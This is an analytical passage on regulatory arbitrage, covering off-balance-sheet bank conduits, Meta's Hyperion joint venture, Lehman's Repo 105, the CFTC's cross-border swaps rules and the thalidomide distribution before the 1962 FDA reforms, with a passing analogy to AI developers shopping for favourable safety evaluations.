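Bringing a conduit into a bank's accounts would have done little for safety if regulators had kept excluding it from capital calculations. In January 2010, the four federal bank regulators withdrew the exclusion they had made permanent in 2004. A bank that consolidated a conduit holding $1 billion of ordinary corporate loans now needed $80 million of capital, up from $8 million. Banks could postpone the effect on their risk-weighted assets for two quarters and phase in part of it over the next two, but they got no such delay for the leverage ratio.

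The regulators also reserved the power to treat a vehicle as consolidated if the bank's capital would otherwise not match its risk. This made the rule harder to avoid, because a bank could persuade its accountants to leave a vehicle off its balance sheet and still have to hold capital against it.

On January 1, 2010, Citigroup added about $137 billion of assets to its balance sheet under the new standards, Bank of America about $100 billion and JPMorgan Chase about $88 billion. Credit card loans made up the largest part. Conduits contributed less, partly because the run of 2007 had already shrunk the market. The return of these assets is very good evidence that the new rules worked, because the banks had kept them off their balance sheets for years and brought them back on the day the standards took effect. The decline in conduits is poor evidence because it began before then.

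A 2018 paper by Yiwei Dou, Stephen Ryan and Biqin Xie found that banks forced by the standards to recognize more securitized assets became less likely than other banks to approve mortgage applications and more likely to sell the mortgages they made. The increase in sales was not necessarily evasion, because selling a mortgage outright passes on its risk, but the risk did move to buyers whom bank regulators might not supervise. The fall in approvals hurt borrowers. Banks that had securitized heavily may also have suffered more from the housing crash, so the accounting change may not explain the whole difference.

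The core of the 2009 test has survived, with some adjustments. Deloitte's *Securitization Accounting* (2014) warned that pending changes "could force deconsolidation of many previously consolidated securitizations." FASB (2015) then amended the rules, mainly to help asset managers who had power over a vehicle but little at stake in it beyond ordinary fees for running it. That seems fair, since they would lose little if the vehicle failed.

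### Rescues that no contract requires

In December 2007 Citigroup took responsibility for SIVs with about $49 billion of assets, although its contracts did not oblige it to. Letting them fail would have damaged its reputation with investors it needed for other business. A rule based only on a bank's legal obligations would miss this exposure.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which writes the international standards for banks, uses the term "step-in risk" for the chance that a bank will support a struggling entity when no contract requires it, or beyond what the contract requires. In guidelines issued in October 2017, the committee told banks to list the unconsolidated entities they were involved with and look for signs that they might rescue one, such as sponsorship, a shared brand or past support. A bank then estimates how much capital and cash a rescue would take, decides how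 to respond, and reports the results to its supervisor.

The committee set no automatic capital charge. A supervisor can respond to what a bank reports, but the bank makes the first assessment and has a reason to find little risk. The guidelines are still useful because they extend the review to entities for which the bank has successfully argued it is not legally responsible.

### Meta's Hyperion data center

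Hyperion is a data center campus that Meta is building in Richland Parish, Louisiana, for its AI work. In October 2025, with construction well under way, Meta (2025) announced that it had moved the project into a joint venture. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The $27 billion budget covers buildings and long-lived power, cooling and network equipment. The Blue Owl funds put in about $7 billion in cash, and Meta received about $3 billion from the venture.

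Most of the money came from lenders. A holding company called Beignet Investor, which owns the Blue Owl share, sold $27.3 billion of bonds, mostly to the fund manager Pimco. Jonathan Weil reported this in a *Wall Street Journal* column that the blog post *Mind The GAAP* (2025) quotes.

Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029. Each lease lasts four years, and Meta can renew it for a total of up to 20. Meta can therefore leave early, but bondholders need about two decades of payments, so Meta provided a residual value guarantee covering the first 16 years of operations. If Meta leaves and certain other conditions are met, it must pay any shortfall between the campus's market value and a set threshold, which starts at about $28 billion and falls over time. For example, if the threshold were $25 billion and the campus were worth $15 billion, Meta would owe $10 billion.

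The guarantee "made all the difference" in attracting lenders, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta's Backstop Is Linchpin for $26 Billion AI Data-Center Deal* (2025). Blue Owl's own investment also has a debt-like guarantee from Meta in case the partnership falls apart, as Wirz reported in *Three AI Megadeals Are Breaking New Ground on Wall Street*. Investors in bank conduits similarly relied on a sponsor's promise.

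Meta does not consolidate the venture. In its March 2026 accounts, it reports its stake on the balance sheet at $2.37 billion and discloses a maximum exposure to loss of $45.99 billion in a note. That maximum is the sum of the stake, the first $12.31 billion of rent, Meta's remaining contributions to construction and the full guarantee. It is not a forecast of losses, but it exceeds the $27 billion cost of the campus.

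### Does Meta control the venture?

With that much exposure, Meta could clearly bear significant losses, so the accounting depends on whether it also has power over the activities that matter most. Meta argues that those activities are decisions about remarketing the campus, such as negotiating with future tenants and selling individual properties. It says it has no power to direct those decisions, even though it manages the construction and will manage the property.

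Weil objected that Meta runs the construction and the data center, and bears the risk of delays and cost overruns. Blue Owl controls the venture's board, but under FAS 167 voting rights alone do not determine who consolidates the venture. He also pointed out that Meta had said it does not direct the key activities, whereas the test is whether it could direct them.

Meta's choice of remarketing as the key activity is convenient, but it has some logic. The venture's income is fairly predictable while Meta is renting, so the greatest uncertainty is what the campus will be worth afterwards. However, remarketing matters only if Meta leaves, and the guarantee would then make Meta pay for much of any fall in value, even if Blue Owl's decisions caused it. Meta could reply that FAS 167 requires power as well as exposure, and that a tenant's right to leave does not give it control of the landlord.

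Weil also criticized how Meta treats the lease and the guarantee. Meta counts only the first four years of rent because it is not "reasonably certain" to renew. It records no liability for the guarantee because a payment is not "probable". He found it hard to believe these two judgments together with the claim that Meta lacks control.

But the two claims about the lease can both be true. Suppose Meta has a 65% chance of renewing when the first lease ends. That probably falls short of reasonable certainty, but a guarantee payment is not probable either, since Meta has only a 35% chance of leaving. Moody's, quoted in Fortune (2026), also says that a company can keep both the later rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet if it is likely, but not reasonably certain, to renew.

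This reasoning gets weaker over a longer period. If Meta has a 65% chance of renewing each time, it has only about a 27% chance of renewing three times. A payment would still be due only if the campus were worth less than the declining threshold. *Mind The GAAP* treats payments as certain, partly because chips wear out or become obsolete within a few years. That argument is weaker here because the $27 billion budget does not include chips. Its other argument, that buildings designed for today's chips may not have enough power and cooling for later ones, is more relevant.

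Meta's auditor, Ernst & Young (EY), accepted the accounting but listed it as a "critical audit matter" in Meta's annual report for 2025. Auditors use this label for material questions that required especially difficult or subjective judgment. The *Wall Street Journal* called it a red flag, in a report excerpted in Slashdot's *Meta Auditor EY Raised Red Flag on Data-Center Accounting*. McKenna, in *Beyond the hype*, disagreed. The label does not indicate whether the accounting is aggressive. She takes EY's acceptance to mean that Meta's conclusion fell within the range the standard allows, and adds that in December 2025 staff of the Securities and Exchange Commission drew attention to the judgment involved in data center deals.

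Whether Hyperion is regulatory arbitrage depends partly on why Meta chose this form. *Mind The GAAP* quotes an analyst's estimate that Meta would pay $6.5 billion more than if it had issued its own bonds, because the interest rate was about one percentage point higher. The extra cost would be closer to $5.5 billion over the 20 years the post gives, and less if the debt is repaid gradually. Still, Meta accepted billions of dollars in extra cost. Some of this paid for a real option to leave, and some may have paid for keeping the debt off its books. Meta's public filings don't show how much it would have paid for each alone.

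The dangers also differ from those of 2007. Conduits had to find new lenders every few weeks, whereas the bonds behind Hyperion run for about 24 years, according to The Straits Times' *The growing financial risks from this AI boom* (2026). Bondholders can sell to each other but can't demand early repayment just because they are nervous. FAS 167 has not put the venture on Meta's balance sheet, but under the accompanying disclosure rules Meta has published its maximum exposure of $46 billion in the notes, where investors can see it.

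Meta has since expanded the project and reused the structure. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* that Meta's planned investment at the site had reached that amount by July 2026. That month Meta also announced a venture with the asset manager BlackRock for a data center in El Paso, Texas, again with an 80/20 ownership split, four-year leases renewable for up to 20 years, and a guarantee from Meta. BlackRock is borrowing $12.5 billion for its share, and the guarantee has a threshold of about $13 billion. In both deals, the guarantee starts out slightly larger than the debt.

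## How banks booked trades through foreign affiliates

A large bank is a group of companies in many countries, and it can often choose which company signs a trade. That choice can determine which country's rules apply, even when the same people negotiate the trade and the same shareholders take any loss. In 2008 Lehman Brothers used its London company to take about $50 billion of securities off its published balance sheet. A few years later, after Congress brought swaps under regulation, American banks used foreign subsidiaries to keep many of their swaps outside the new rules.

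### How Repo 105 worked

Investment banks borrow much of their cash through repurchase agreements, or repos. The bank hands over securities for cash and agrees to buy them back a few days later at a slightly higher price. Accountants treat an ordinary repo as a loan, so the securities stay on the bank's balance sheet and the cash it must repay appears as a debt.

Lehman found a way to count some repos as sales. Under the accounting standard of the time, SFAS 140, a bank kept control of its securities if it had received enough cash to cover nearly all the cost of replacing them. Cash worth 98% of the securities was clearly enough, according to the standard. Lehman therefore handed over at least $105 of bonds for every $100 of cash, and reasoned that it had given up control because $100 would not buy replacements worth $105. (For shares, it handed over at least $108.)

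The deals followed the same pattern each quarter:

1. Shortly before the quarter ended, Lehman transferred $105 of bonds and received $100 in cash.
2. It removed the bonds from its balance sheet. It recorded no debt, only a $5 asset for its right to buy back $105 of bonds for $100.
3. It used the cash to repay other debts, so its reported assets and debts both fell.
4. A few days into the new quarter, it borrowed the money to buy the bonds back and returned them to its balance sheet.

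The fullest account is *Report of Anton R. Valukas, Examiner* (Valukas, 2010), by the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner. Valukas found that Lehman could have borrowed more cheaply through ordinary repos, using the same securities and mostly the same lenders, and concluded that it used Repo 105 only to shrink its reported balance sheet. In February 2008 the head of one trading group asked a colleague to cut the balance sheet by another $2 billion, through Repo 105 or real sales, and added, "Cost is irrelevant, we need to do it."

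### Why the deals ran through London

For a repo to count as a sale, Lehman had to provide extra collateral, and the securities had to be out of reach of its creditors if it went bankrupt. Auditors normally wanted a lawyer's opinion that the transfer was a "true sale", and Lehman could not find an American law firm willing to give one.

The London law firm Linklaters gave a legal opinion under English law in 2001 and updated it twice. It addressed the opinion to Lehman Brothers International (Europe), the group's London broker, for that company's benefit alone, although Lehman could show it to its auditors. Nobody suggested that Linklaters had broken UK law, according to the ABA Journal's *Lehman Used Linklaters Opinion to Justify Aggressive Accounting, Report Says*.

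Lehman's American companies could use the opinion only by going through the firm's London broker. An American company passed its bonds to the London broker in an internal repo. The broker then made the Repo 105 deal with a European lender, and the parent added the missing $5 so that the American company received the full $105. When the deal ended, the bonds came back by the same route. At the three quarter-ends that Valukas examined most closely, American companies supplied $8.3 billion, $14.9 billion and $13.6 billion of the securities, about 21% to 30% of the total.

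Lehman's former financial controller, Ed Grieb, knew that no American firm would give the opinion and that American companies were sending securities to London solely for these deals. He told Valukas that this had not worried him because "I never linked the issues in my head."

Lawyers call this opinion shopping, which means asking one adviser after another until one gives the answer the client needs. The adviser doesn't have to be dishonest. Linklaters answered a question about English law and did not mention American accounting rules in its letter. But someone who sees only the favorable letter can't tell how many firms declined to write one. An AI developer could mislead a safety committee in the same way by commissioning several outside evaluations of a model and passing on only the most reassuring one.

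### The effect on Lehman's reported leverage

From mid-2007, investors and rating agencies pressed investment banks to reduce their leverage. Lehman preferred to measure net leverage, which was its assets, after certain exclusions, divided by its tangible equity.

| Quarter ending | Securities removed | Reported net leverage | Without Repo 105 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 30, 2007 | $38.6 billion | 16.1 | 17.8 | 1.7 |
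| February 29, 2008 | $49.1 billion | 15.4 | 17.3 | 1.9 |
| May 31, 2008 | $50.4 billion | 12.1 | 13.9 | 1.8 |

In May 2008, Lehman used Repo 105 to remove $50.4 billion of securities from its balance sheet, which lowered its leverage ratio from 13.9 to 12.1. This implies that it had about $28 billion of tangible equity. To get the same reduction without Repo 105 or selling assets, Lehman would have had to raise roughly $4 billion of equity, about 15% more than it had, and use it to repay debt. According to papers prepared by its auditor, Ernst & Young, a change of 0.1 in the ratio was usually material, and Repo 105 changed it by at least 17 times that amount.

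The figures also show that Lehman really was reducing its leverage. The reported ratio fell by 4.0 between November and May, and would have fallen by 3.9 without Repo 105. The deals made Lehman look safer than it was at each date but had little effect on the six-month trend.

Valukas did not decide whether the deals complied with SFAS 140. The stronger case against Lehman concerned disclosure. Even if the classification lawfully used a loophole, Lehman told investors in its published accounts that it treated repos as loans, which was untrue. Its directors, its regulators and the rating agencies did not know about Repo 105. Valukas concluded that there was enough evidence to support claims against four senior executives over misleading reports, and against Ernst & Young for malpractice.

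### The accounting change of 2011

In April 2011 FASB removed the collateral test. Under FASB's *Transfers and Servicing (Topic 860)* (2011), a bank keeps control of the securities it transfers, and must record a loan, if an agreement made as part of the original transfer gives it both the right and the duty to buy back substantially the same securities before they mature, at a price it can determine in advance. Accounting Today's *FASB Changes Rules for Lehman-like Repo Agreements* linked the change directly to Lehman's deals.

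FASB made the English opinion useless for recording a Repo 105 deal as a sale, without trying to regulate opinion shopping. To record a sale, a bank had to show both that the securities were legally out of its creditors' reach and that it had given up control of them. A Repo 105 deal would now fail the control requirement even if an English lawyer said the securities were out of creditors' reach.

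The effect of the change is hard to measure. Lehman's staff believed by late 2007 that no other large investment bank was still using such deals, and Lehman had failed by the time FASB acted. The new wording also covered only agreements to buy securities back before they matured. The brokerage MF Global, which collapsed in October 2011, had financed about $6 billion of European government bonds with repos that ended when the bonds matured, and had counted the repos as sales. FASB did not require firms to book such repos as loans until 2014.

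### The 2013 guidance on swaps

A swap is a contract to exchange payments. For example, a company with a floating-rate loan might pay a bank a fixed rate and receive a floating rate in return. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) authority over most of the American swaps market. Dealers had to register, trade standard swaps on regulated platforms, report prices publicly, and send the trades to a clearinghouse, which stands between the two sides and collects collateral from both.

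Congress limited these rules to activities in the United States, except for foreign activities that had a "direct and significant connection" to American commerce or broke CFTC rules against evasion. The CFTC's *Interpretive Guidance and Policy Statement Regarding Compliance with Certain Swap Regulations* (2013) set out how the commission would apply this provision.

Its leading example was the insurer AIG. Much of AIG's business in credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, went through a London office, and the American parent guaranteed the contracts. When the contracts lost value, the parent needed more than $112.5 billion from the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and nearly $70 billion from the Treasury and the Federal Reserve. The CFTC therefore generally applied the rules on clearing, collateral, platform trading and reporting when a foreign affiliate with an American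 company's guarantee traded swaps with a registered dealer, even a foreign one.

The commission interpreted "guarantee" broadly enough to include a keepwell, a parent's promise to keep its subsidiary solvent. The guidance also covered "conduit affiliates", foreign companies that regularly passed the risk of their swaps back to an American affiliate through matching internal trades. The term is unrelated to the commercial paper conduits of 2007.

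When a foreign affiliate that was neither guaranteed nor a conduit traded with another foreign company in the same position, the CFTC did not expect either side to follow the transaction rules, because foreign regulators had a stronger interest in the trade. Yet the guidance described how Bear Stearns had lent money to two failing Cayman Islands hedge funds in 2007, although it had no legal duty to support them. The commission knew that a parent might cover an affiliate's losses without a guarantee, but its main test still depended on whether a guarantee existed.

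### How banks removed the guarantees

Suppose a New York bank guarantees the swaps that its London subsidiary sells to a French insurer. If the bank withdraws its guarantee, the subsidiary becomes a de-guaranteed affiliate. It can keep the same staff, customers and owner, but its trades with the insurer no longer have to follow the American transaction rules.

The insurer loses the right to demand payment from the New York parent if the subsidiary fails. The change protects the bank's shareholders less than it might appear to. They still own the subsidiary and bear its losses up to the value of their investment, and the parent may rescue it to protect its own reputation.

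In *Too Big to Fail U.S. Banks' Regulatory Alchemy* (2018), Greenberger, a law professor who once ran the CFTC's trading and markets division, describes how the practice spread. In August 2013, about a month after the guidance appeared, the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), which writes the industry's standard contracts, privately sent its members wording that removed the guarantees, without notifying the CFTC. Greenberger says ISDA relied on footnote 563, one of 662 in the guidance.

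The commission deliberately drew the distinction that the banks relied on, although his emphasis on an obscure footnote makes the gap sound like a drafting accident. The main text of the guidance also excluded trades between foreign companies that were neither guaranteed nor conduits, and it expressly applied that exclusion to foreign dealers with American owners. The distinction was weak because a bank could move to the other side of it by amending a contract.

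Greenberger says that a substantial part of the American swaps market moved to de-guaranteed affiliates, but he relies mainly on press reports and the views of industry experts. CFTC commissioner Berkovitz (2020) later gave firmer figures in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Dan M. Berkovitz on the Final Rule*. He reported that several American banks booked more than 10% of their swaps with other banks, by face value, through foreign subsidiaries in a recent year, and that some booked close to 50%. These figures show that the practice was large by 2020, but not how much of it was new or why the banks did it.

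### Trades arranged by staff in the United States

The CFTC soon found that some of these trades were foreign mainly in legal form. Greenberger describes bank employees in the United States arranging, negotiating and executing swaps that the bank then formally assigned to a foreign subsidiary whose swaps it no longer guaranteed.

Footnote 513 of the guidance required the American branch of a foreign dealer to follow the transaction rules, citing the commission's "strong supervisory interest" in dealing within the country, whoever the counterparty was. A branch is part of the same legal company as its head office. A London subsidiary that borrowed staff from its New York parent had no branch in New York, so a bank could argue that the footnote did not apply to it. But the footnote's reasoning supported applying the rules anyway, because the dealing still took place in New York.

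On November 14, 2013, CFTC staff adopted the broader reading, advising that a foreign dealer generally had to follow the transaction rules if it regularly used people in the United States to arrange, negotiate or execute its swaps. Foreign dealers, including subsidiaries of American banks, objected and warned that they might move the work abroad. Twelve days later, the staff promised not to enforce most of the advice for trades with most foreign customers. They extended that promise six times, so the advice had almost no practical effect.

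### Guarantee, consolidation or location

In May 2016, the CFTC tried another approach in a rule on margin, the collateral parties post for swaps that don't go through a clearinghouse. The rule covered a foreign dealer if an American parent consolidated it in its financial statements, even if the parent withdrew its guarantee. Lawyers expected the rule to place "tighter but potentially confusing restrictions" on overseas booking, according to GlobalCapital's *CFTC goes complex on swap rules*.

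| What regulators looked at | How a bank could avoid the test | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| A guarantee from an American company (2013 guidance) | Withdraw the guarantee | The CFTC narrowed it in 2020, and its staff extended the narrower version in 2025 |
| Consolidation with an American parent (2016 margin rule) | Restructure ownership and control so that the parent no longer consolidates the affiliate | It applied only to margin, and the CFTC withdrew a plan to use it more widely |
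| Where staff arrange, negotiate or execute the trade (2013 staff advice) | Move the staff abroad, or limit what they do in the United States | CFTC staff suspended most of it after 12 days, and the commission rejected it in 2020 |

Consolidation is the best of these tests for showing where losses will fall. A bank would have to give up real control or a real financial interest to escape it, which is much harder than amending a contract. But the test is only as reliable as the accounting judgment behind it, and the margin rule applied only to dealers that bank regulators did not supervise for margin.

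The location test can cover people who conduct American business in a foreign company's name, but it also covers a French bank whose New York trader sells a swap to a German manufacturer, even though any loss would fall mostly in Europe. It is also the test that banks can most easily avoid by moving jobs abroad. It makes most sense for rules about conduct and transparency, which concern how people trade, and less for rules meant to protect an American parent from losses.

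### From the 2016 proposal to the 2020 rule

In October 2016 the CFTC proposed using both consolidation and location. American-owned foreign subsidiaries would have had to count more of their swaps toward the threshold for registering as dealers. The proposal also defined arranging, negotiating and executing a trade, and would have subjected such trades to standards for dealing with customers.

The proposal dealt with registration and customer standards, while clearing, platform trading and public reporting were separate requirements, so Greenberger's claim that it would have closed the loopholes completely seems too strong. The CFTC had not finished the proposal when the Trump administration took office in January 2017. Greenberger predicted in 2018 that it never would, and the CFTC withdrew the proposal in January 2020.

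The CFTC replaced its earlier guidance with *Cross-Border Application of the Registration Thresholds and Certain Requirements* (2020). For the requirements it covered, the new rule counted a guarantee only if the customer had a legal right to collect from the guarantor, so a keepwell that gave the customer no such right no longer counted. The rule also dropped the conduit affiliate category and made the location of staff irrelevant.

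The narrower definition of a guarantee came largely from the 2016 margin rule (Mayer Brown, 2025). It did less harm there because the rule's consolidation test covered many of the affiliates that the definition excluded. The 2020 rule adopted the definition without the broad consolidation test. Instead, it created the "significant risk subsidiary" category for large foreign subsidiaries of American groups with more than $50 billion in assets. The category excluded subsidiaries already supervised by the Federal Reserve or by foreign regulators that met certain standards.

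When the CFTC proposed the category, it conceded that "few, if any" companies would belong to it. Berkovitz stressed this in his dissent and added that a bank approaching the size limit could set up another subsidiary. Americans for Financial Reform, a campaign group, made a similar criticism. The CFTC replied that its rule covered more than the 2013 guidance, which did not make unguaranteed affiliates count their trades with other foreigners at all. That was correct, but the wider coverage would have little effect if hardly any company qualified.

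Berkovitz also described how the rule would let employees of two American banks negotiate a swap with each other in the United States and book it between their foreign subsidiaries. As long as neither parent gave an explicit guarantee, the trade would not count toward the threshold for registering as a dealer and would escape the CFTC's transaction rules. Both American parents would still bear the risk through their consolidated accounts.

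### The SEC's rule and the 2025 change

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates roughly 5% of the market, mainly swaps based on individual securities. It kept a test based on where a dealer's staff work. Under a rule the SEC adopted in 2016, a foreign dealer working out whether it must register generally has to count trades that its staff in the United States arrange, negotiate or execute. In December 2019 the SEC added a conditional exception for trades that a registered American affiliate handles.

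A hedge fund trade group, the Alternative Investment Management Association, urged the CFTC to follow the SEC's approach. Banking groups replied that the agencies' approaches differed for good reason, because Congress had defined the swaps the SEC oversees as securities and the SEC already regulated brokers according to where they did business. This is a reasonable legal explanation, but it doesn't show that a dealer's conduct in New York matters less when the swap is based on interest rates.

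CFTC staff relaxed the rules again on December 9, 2025. The 2020 rule did not cover clearing, platform trading and public reporting, so these had remained under the 2013 guidance. In Letter 25-42, the staff said they would not recommend enforcement against firms that applied the narrower 2020 definitions to these requirements. Sidley's *U.S. CFTC Staff Issues No-Action Relief to Simplify Cross-Border Swaps Regulation* (2026) notes that firms may also now ignore the conduit affiliate test, so some offshore affiliates may no longer be subject to requirements that used to apply to them.

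ISDA was one of the three industry groups that asked for the letter. The groups' complaint was fair, because firms had been working with three definitions of a guarantee and of a "U.S. person". Baker McKenzie's *United States CFTC harmonizes cross border rules* (2025) adds that the 2020 definitions are closer to the SEC's. The staff could also have ended the confusion by choosing a broad definition, but they chose the narrowest. The letter has no expiry date, although the CFTC can withdraw it or replace it with a rule. Sidley does not list the margin rule's consolidation test among those that firms may ignore.

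### Did trading move abroad?

*Centralized Trading, Transparency, and Interest Rate Swap Market Liquidity* (Benos, Payne and Vasios, 2020) provides the best evidence that trading moved. The researchers compared trading in interest rate swaps before and after the United States required its banks and investors to trade the most standard contracts on regulated platforms. Trading between dealers in euro swaps shifted from the United States to Europe. They interpret this as dealers trying to avoid the more competitive platforms and keep their market power.

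In a comment to the CFTC that Berkovitz quotes, the trading firm Citadel said that after the agency's staff suspended the location test, dealers began to book euro swaps with each other almost exclusively through non-American companies. Citadel described this pattern as "consistent with (although not direct proof of)" dealers choosing a desk to avoid the platforms.

The timing suggests that the American rules probably caused the shift, but European dealers may have wanted to avoid both the competition and the cost of complying with a second set of rules. Euro swaps were also easy to move because dealers already had large euro businesses in Europe. The study also found that trading became cheaper and easier in the contracts most affected by the platform rule, so the rule worked where it applied, even though some dealers moved part of their business outside its scope.

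### Evasion or respect for foreign regulators?

Greenberger calls it "self-evident" evasion when a bank removes a guarantee but American staff still execute the trades. Congress had extended the law abroad to prevent another AIG, and in his view the banks avoided the regulation without removing the danger. If a subsidiary that had lost its guarantee brought down its parent, American taxpayers would have to pay for the rescue. He expected no help from the CFTC or Congress, so he urged state attorneys general to sue under Dodd-Frank on behalf of their citizens.

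The charge is strongest for trades that American staff completed before the bank assigned the contracts to a foreign affiliate, because the bank changed little except the name on the contract. It is weaker for trades that a London subsidiary's own staff made with European customers. The CFTC had published a policy that excluded such trades, and a bank that withdrew a guarantee and accepted the commercial consequences was following that policy, even if it did so only to avoid the rules.

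The case for deferring to foreign regulators rests on comity, the principle that countries should respect each other's authority over what happens in their territory. If a London company sells a swap to a French customer, British and European regulators have an interest in the trade, and American rules may duplicate or contradict theirs. Few other countries had finished their own reforms in 2013, but by September 2019, 16 members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body that coordinates financial regulation, had comprehensive margin rules in force, according to the CFTC.

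The CFTC also argued against the location test on the grounds that it kept its power to punish fraud and manipulation in the United States, and that no other major regulator applied its own rules to American firms based on where staff arranged a trade. It said that it had seen no harm to its oversight, or to the market's integrity and transparency, in the years when its staff did not enforce the test. Citadel disagreed about transparency and argued that these trades should at least be subject to reporting rules so that the commission could watch for abuses.

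Berkovitz accepted much of the case for comity. He had voted for every proposal before him to let firms follow comparable foreign rules instead of American ones, an arrangement known as substituted compliance. But he objected that the 2020 rule weakened the standard for judging foreign rules and deferred to foreign regulators even on trades that firms negotiated and booked in the United States. He also argued that "global financial rescues are American," rejecting the idea that the risk stayed abroad.

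The CFTC is right that most of the financial risk lies in Europe when a French bank's New York staff arrange a swap with a German customer. But if the dealer is a subsidiary of an American bank, its losses can reach the United States, as Berkovitz argues. The 2020 rule made the location of staff irrelevant in both cases, and its category for risky subsidiaries was too narrow to compensate for that.

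Substituted compliance is also a much safer way to defer to foreign regulators than excluding a trade from the rules, because the CFTC must first compare the foreign rules with its own and can refuse. The exclusion for trades between two unguaranteed foreign affiliates required no such comparison. The commission said that similar foreign rules would apply "in most cases" to trades arranged by American staff, but the exclusion applied whether or not they did.

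## How drugs reach patients before approval

The closest long-running parallel to a release veto is the power of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to refuse a new drug. That power can't be absolute, because testing whether a drug works requires giving it to people, and some patients will die before the tests finish. Unapproved drugs have therefore always reached patients by other routes. In the early 1960s the drug company Merrell supplied as many as 20,000 Americans with thalidomide, a sedative that causes severe birth defects, while the FDA was refusing to approve it. Merrell did this by describing the distribution as research, which was simpler than rebooking swaps through foreign subsidiaries, as banks had to do.

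### Thalidomide as an "investigation"

A 1938 law required drug companies to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe before they marketed it. If the agency did not respond within 60 days, sales could begin. Testing was much less restricted. Junod writes in *FDA and Clinical Drug Trials* that the FDA could have written rules for experimental drugs under the same law, but did not use this authority to regulate trials until 1961. William Goodrich, the agency's chief counsel, recalled that a company's physician would hand samples to local doctors and ask them to report how they liked the drug.

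In September 1960, Merrell applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide. The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the agency a month earlier and whose supervisors expected a sleeping pill to be an easy case. In *Autobiographical Reflections*, published by the FDA, she recalls that the application contained reports from about thirty doctors, many of them "more testimonials than scientific studies." She returned it as incomplete, and did so again when Merrell resubmitted it. Early in 1961 she read in a British journal that long-term users had suffered painful nerve damage. She then asked for evidence that the drug was safe in pregnancy, and Merrell had almost none.

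Kelsey's refusal kept thalidomide off the market, but patients still received it. The FDA believed that thirty or forty doctors were testing the drug. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* reports that Merrell had actually sent more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. The company told many of these doctors that approval was close and that they need not bother much with records. When Kelsey later saw the instructions to Merrell's sales staff, she concluded that the company's main purpose was to make doctors familiar with the drug.

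Merrell's conduct fits the definition of regulatory arbitrage well. The company put the drug into ordinary use and got doctors into the habit of prescribing it, as a launch would, but called it an investigation. The fit is not perfect, because Merrell was giving out samples and had to wait for its revenue.

The FDA could have discovered the distribution earlier. When it asked Merrell to check with its investigators about nerve damage, its letter referred to doctors whose patients had taken the drug for about four months. Kelsey thought this wording gave the company an excuse to leave out the other thousand doctors.

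The omission mattered after November 1961, when the German manufacturer withdrew thalidomide because of the birth defects. Merrell told the FDA the next day but sent warnings to only 37 American doctors. According to Scientific American's *Where Did All the Thalidomide Pills Distributed in the U.S. Go?*, these were the doctors it had named in its application. The FDA received the full list in April 1962, and its inspectors then had to visit more than 1,000 doctors to collect the remaining pills. Most Americans first heard of the danger that July, when the *Washington Post* put Kelsey on its front page.

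In FDA's *50th Anniversary of the Kefauver-Harris Drug Amendments of 1962*, agency historian John Swann says thalidomide affected about 17 American newborns. He traces about ten cases to Merrell's distribution and the rest to pills that parents had brought from abroad. Tantibanchachai attributes all 17 to Merrell's patients, but Kelsey's account supports Swann's division. Swann also says over 600 pregnant women took the drug, while Tantibanchachai says at least 207 did.

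The true harm was probably greater, because doctors kept poor records and nobody knows how many miscarriages the drug caused. Still, thalidomide injured at least 8,000 children worldwide. Although Merrell partly got around the FDA's refusal, the refusal almost certainly prevented a disaster on that scale in the United States.

### How the 1963 rules closed the route

Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments in October 1962, and new rules on experimental drugs took effect early the next year. The best-known change required companies to prove a drug effective as well as safe. As Glauberman (1997) points out in *The Real Thalidomide Baby*, this requirement would not have stopped thalidomide, which worked well as a sedative. Less famous provisions dealt with what Merrell had done.

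| What happened with thalidomide | What the law and rules required afterwards |
|---|---|
| Merrell chose when and how widely to start testing | The company must first send the FDA its animal data, its plan for the trial and the investigators' qualifications |
| The FDA knew of thirty or forty doctors out of more than 1,000 | The company must report new investigators as it adds them |
| Many doctors kept few records | Investigators must keep records and report adverse effects |
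| Some doctors passed the drug to colleagues | Investigators must supervise its use personally and not give it to other investigators |
| Many patients did not know the drug was experimental | Patients must give informed consent |

Congress also ended automatic approval, so the FDA's silence no longer allowed a company to sell a drug.

FDA staff called the new application an IND, originally short for a notice of "claimed investigational exemption for a new drug". That name describes the arrangement better than the usual expansion, "investigational new drug", because companies could still give an unapproved drug to people, but only if they applied for an exemption and kept to its terms.

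Under the current federal rules, published online in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, a company may not promote an experimental drug as safe or effective, distribute it commercially or test-market it. It also may not "unduly prolong" a trial once it has enough data to apply for approval. Without that limit, a company could avoid full review by keeping a drug in testing indefinitely, much as a software company can leave a product in "preview" for years.

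The new rules did not work immediately. Kelsey, who ran the office that reviewed INDs, recalls that dimethyl sulfoxide (DMSO) later spread in much the same way as thalidomide, and that the FDA again learned afterwards who had received it. Her office had only about a dozen physicians. It started with two or three hundred INDs, and by the mid-1970s the agency was receiving 600 to 900 a year. Her staff compared doctors' own files with the results the doctors had submitted and found that some had falsified data.

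The FDA responded in the mid-1960s by giving the same teams responsibility for a drug's trials and its approval, so that no office could assume another was watching. In 1967 it set up a separate unit under Kelsey to inspect investigators, and it could bar the worst of them from receiving experimental drugs. When she recorded her recollections, Kelsey believed the agency knew exactly who was testing which drugs. She was judging her own work, but her account suggests that the 1963 rules depended heavily on the inspections that followed.

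The amendments also had a downside. The FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before 1962 and 15.7 a year in the following decade, according to Tantibanchachai. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1973 that the law was preventing about 25 new drugs a year. Losing some of these would have mattered little, since experts had told Congress that most new drugs were no better than the old ones, but a stricter review also delays drugs that work.

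### The case for earlier access

The death of a patient waiting for a good drug is much less visible than a death caused by a bad drug, because it looks like the result of the disease. Glauberman quotes former FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt as saying that Congress had held hundreds of hearings on drugs the agency had wrongly approved, but "rarely, if ever" one on a failure to approve. An agency under such pressure will tend to be too cautious.

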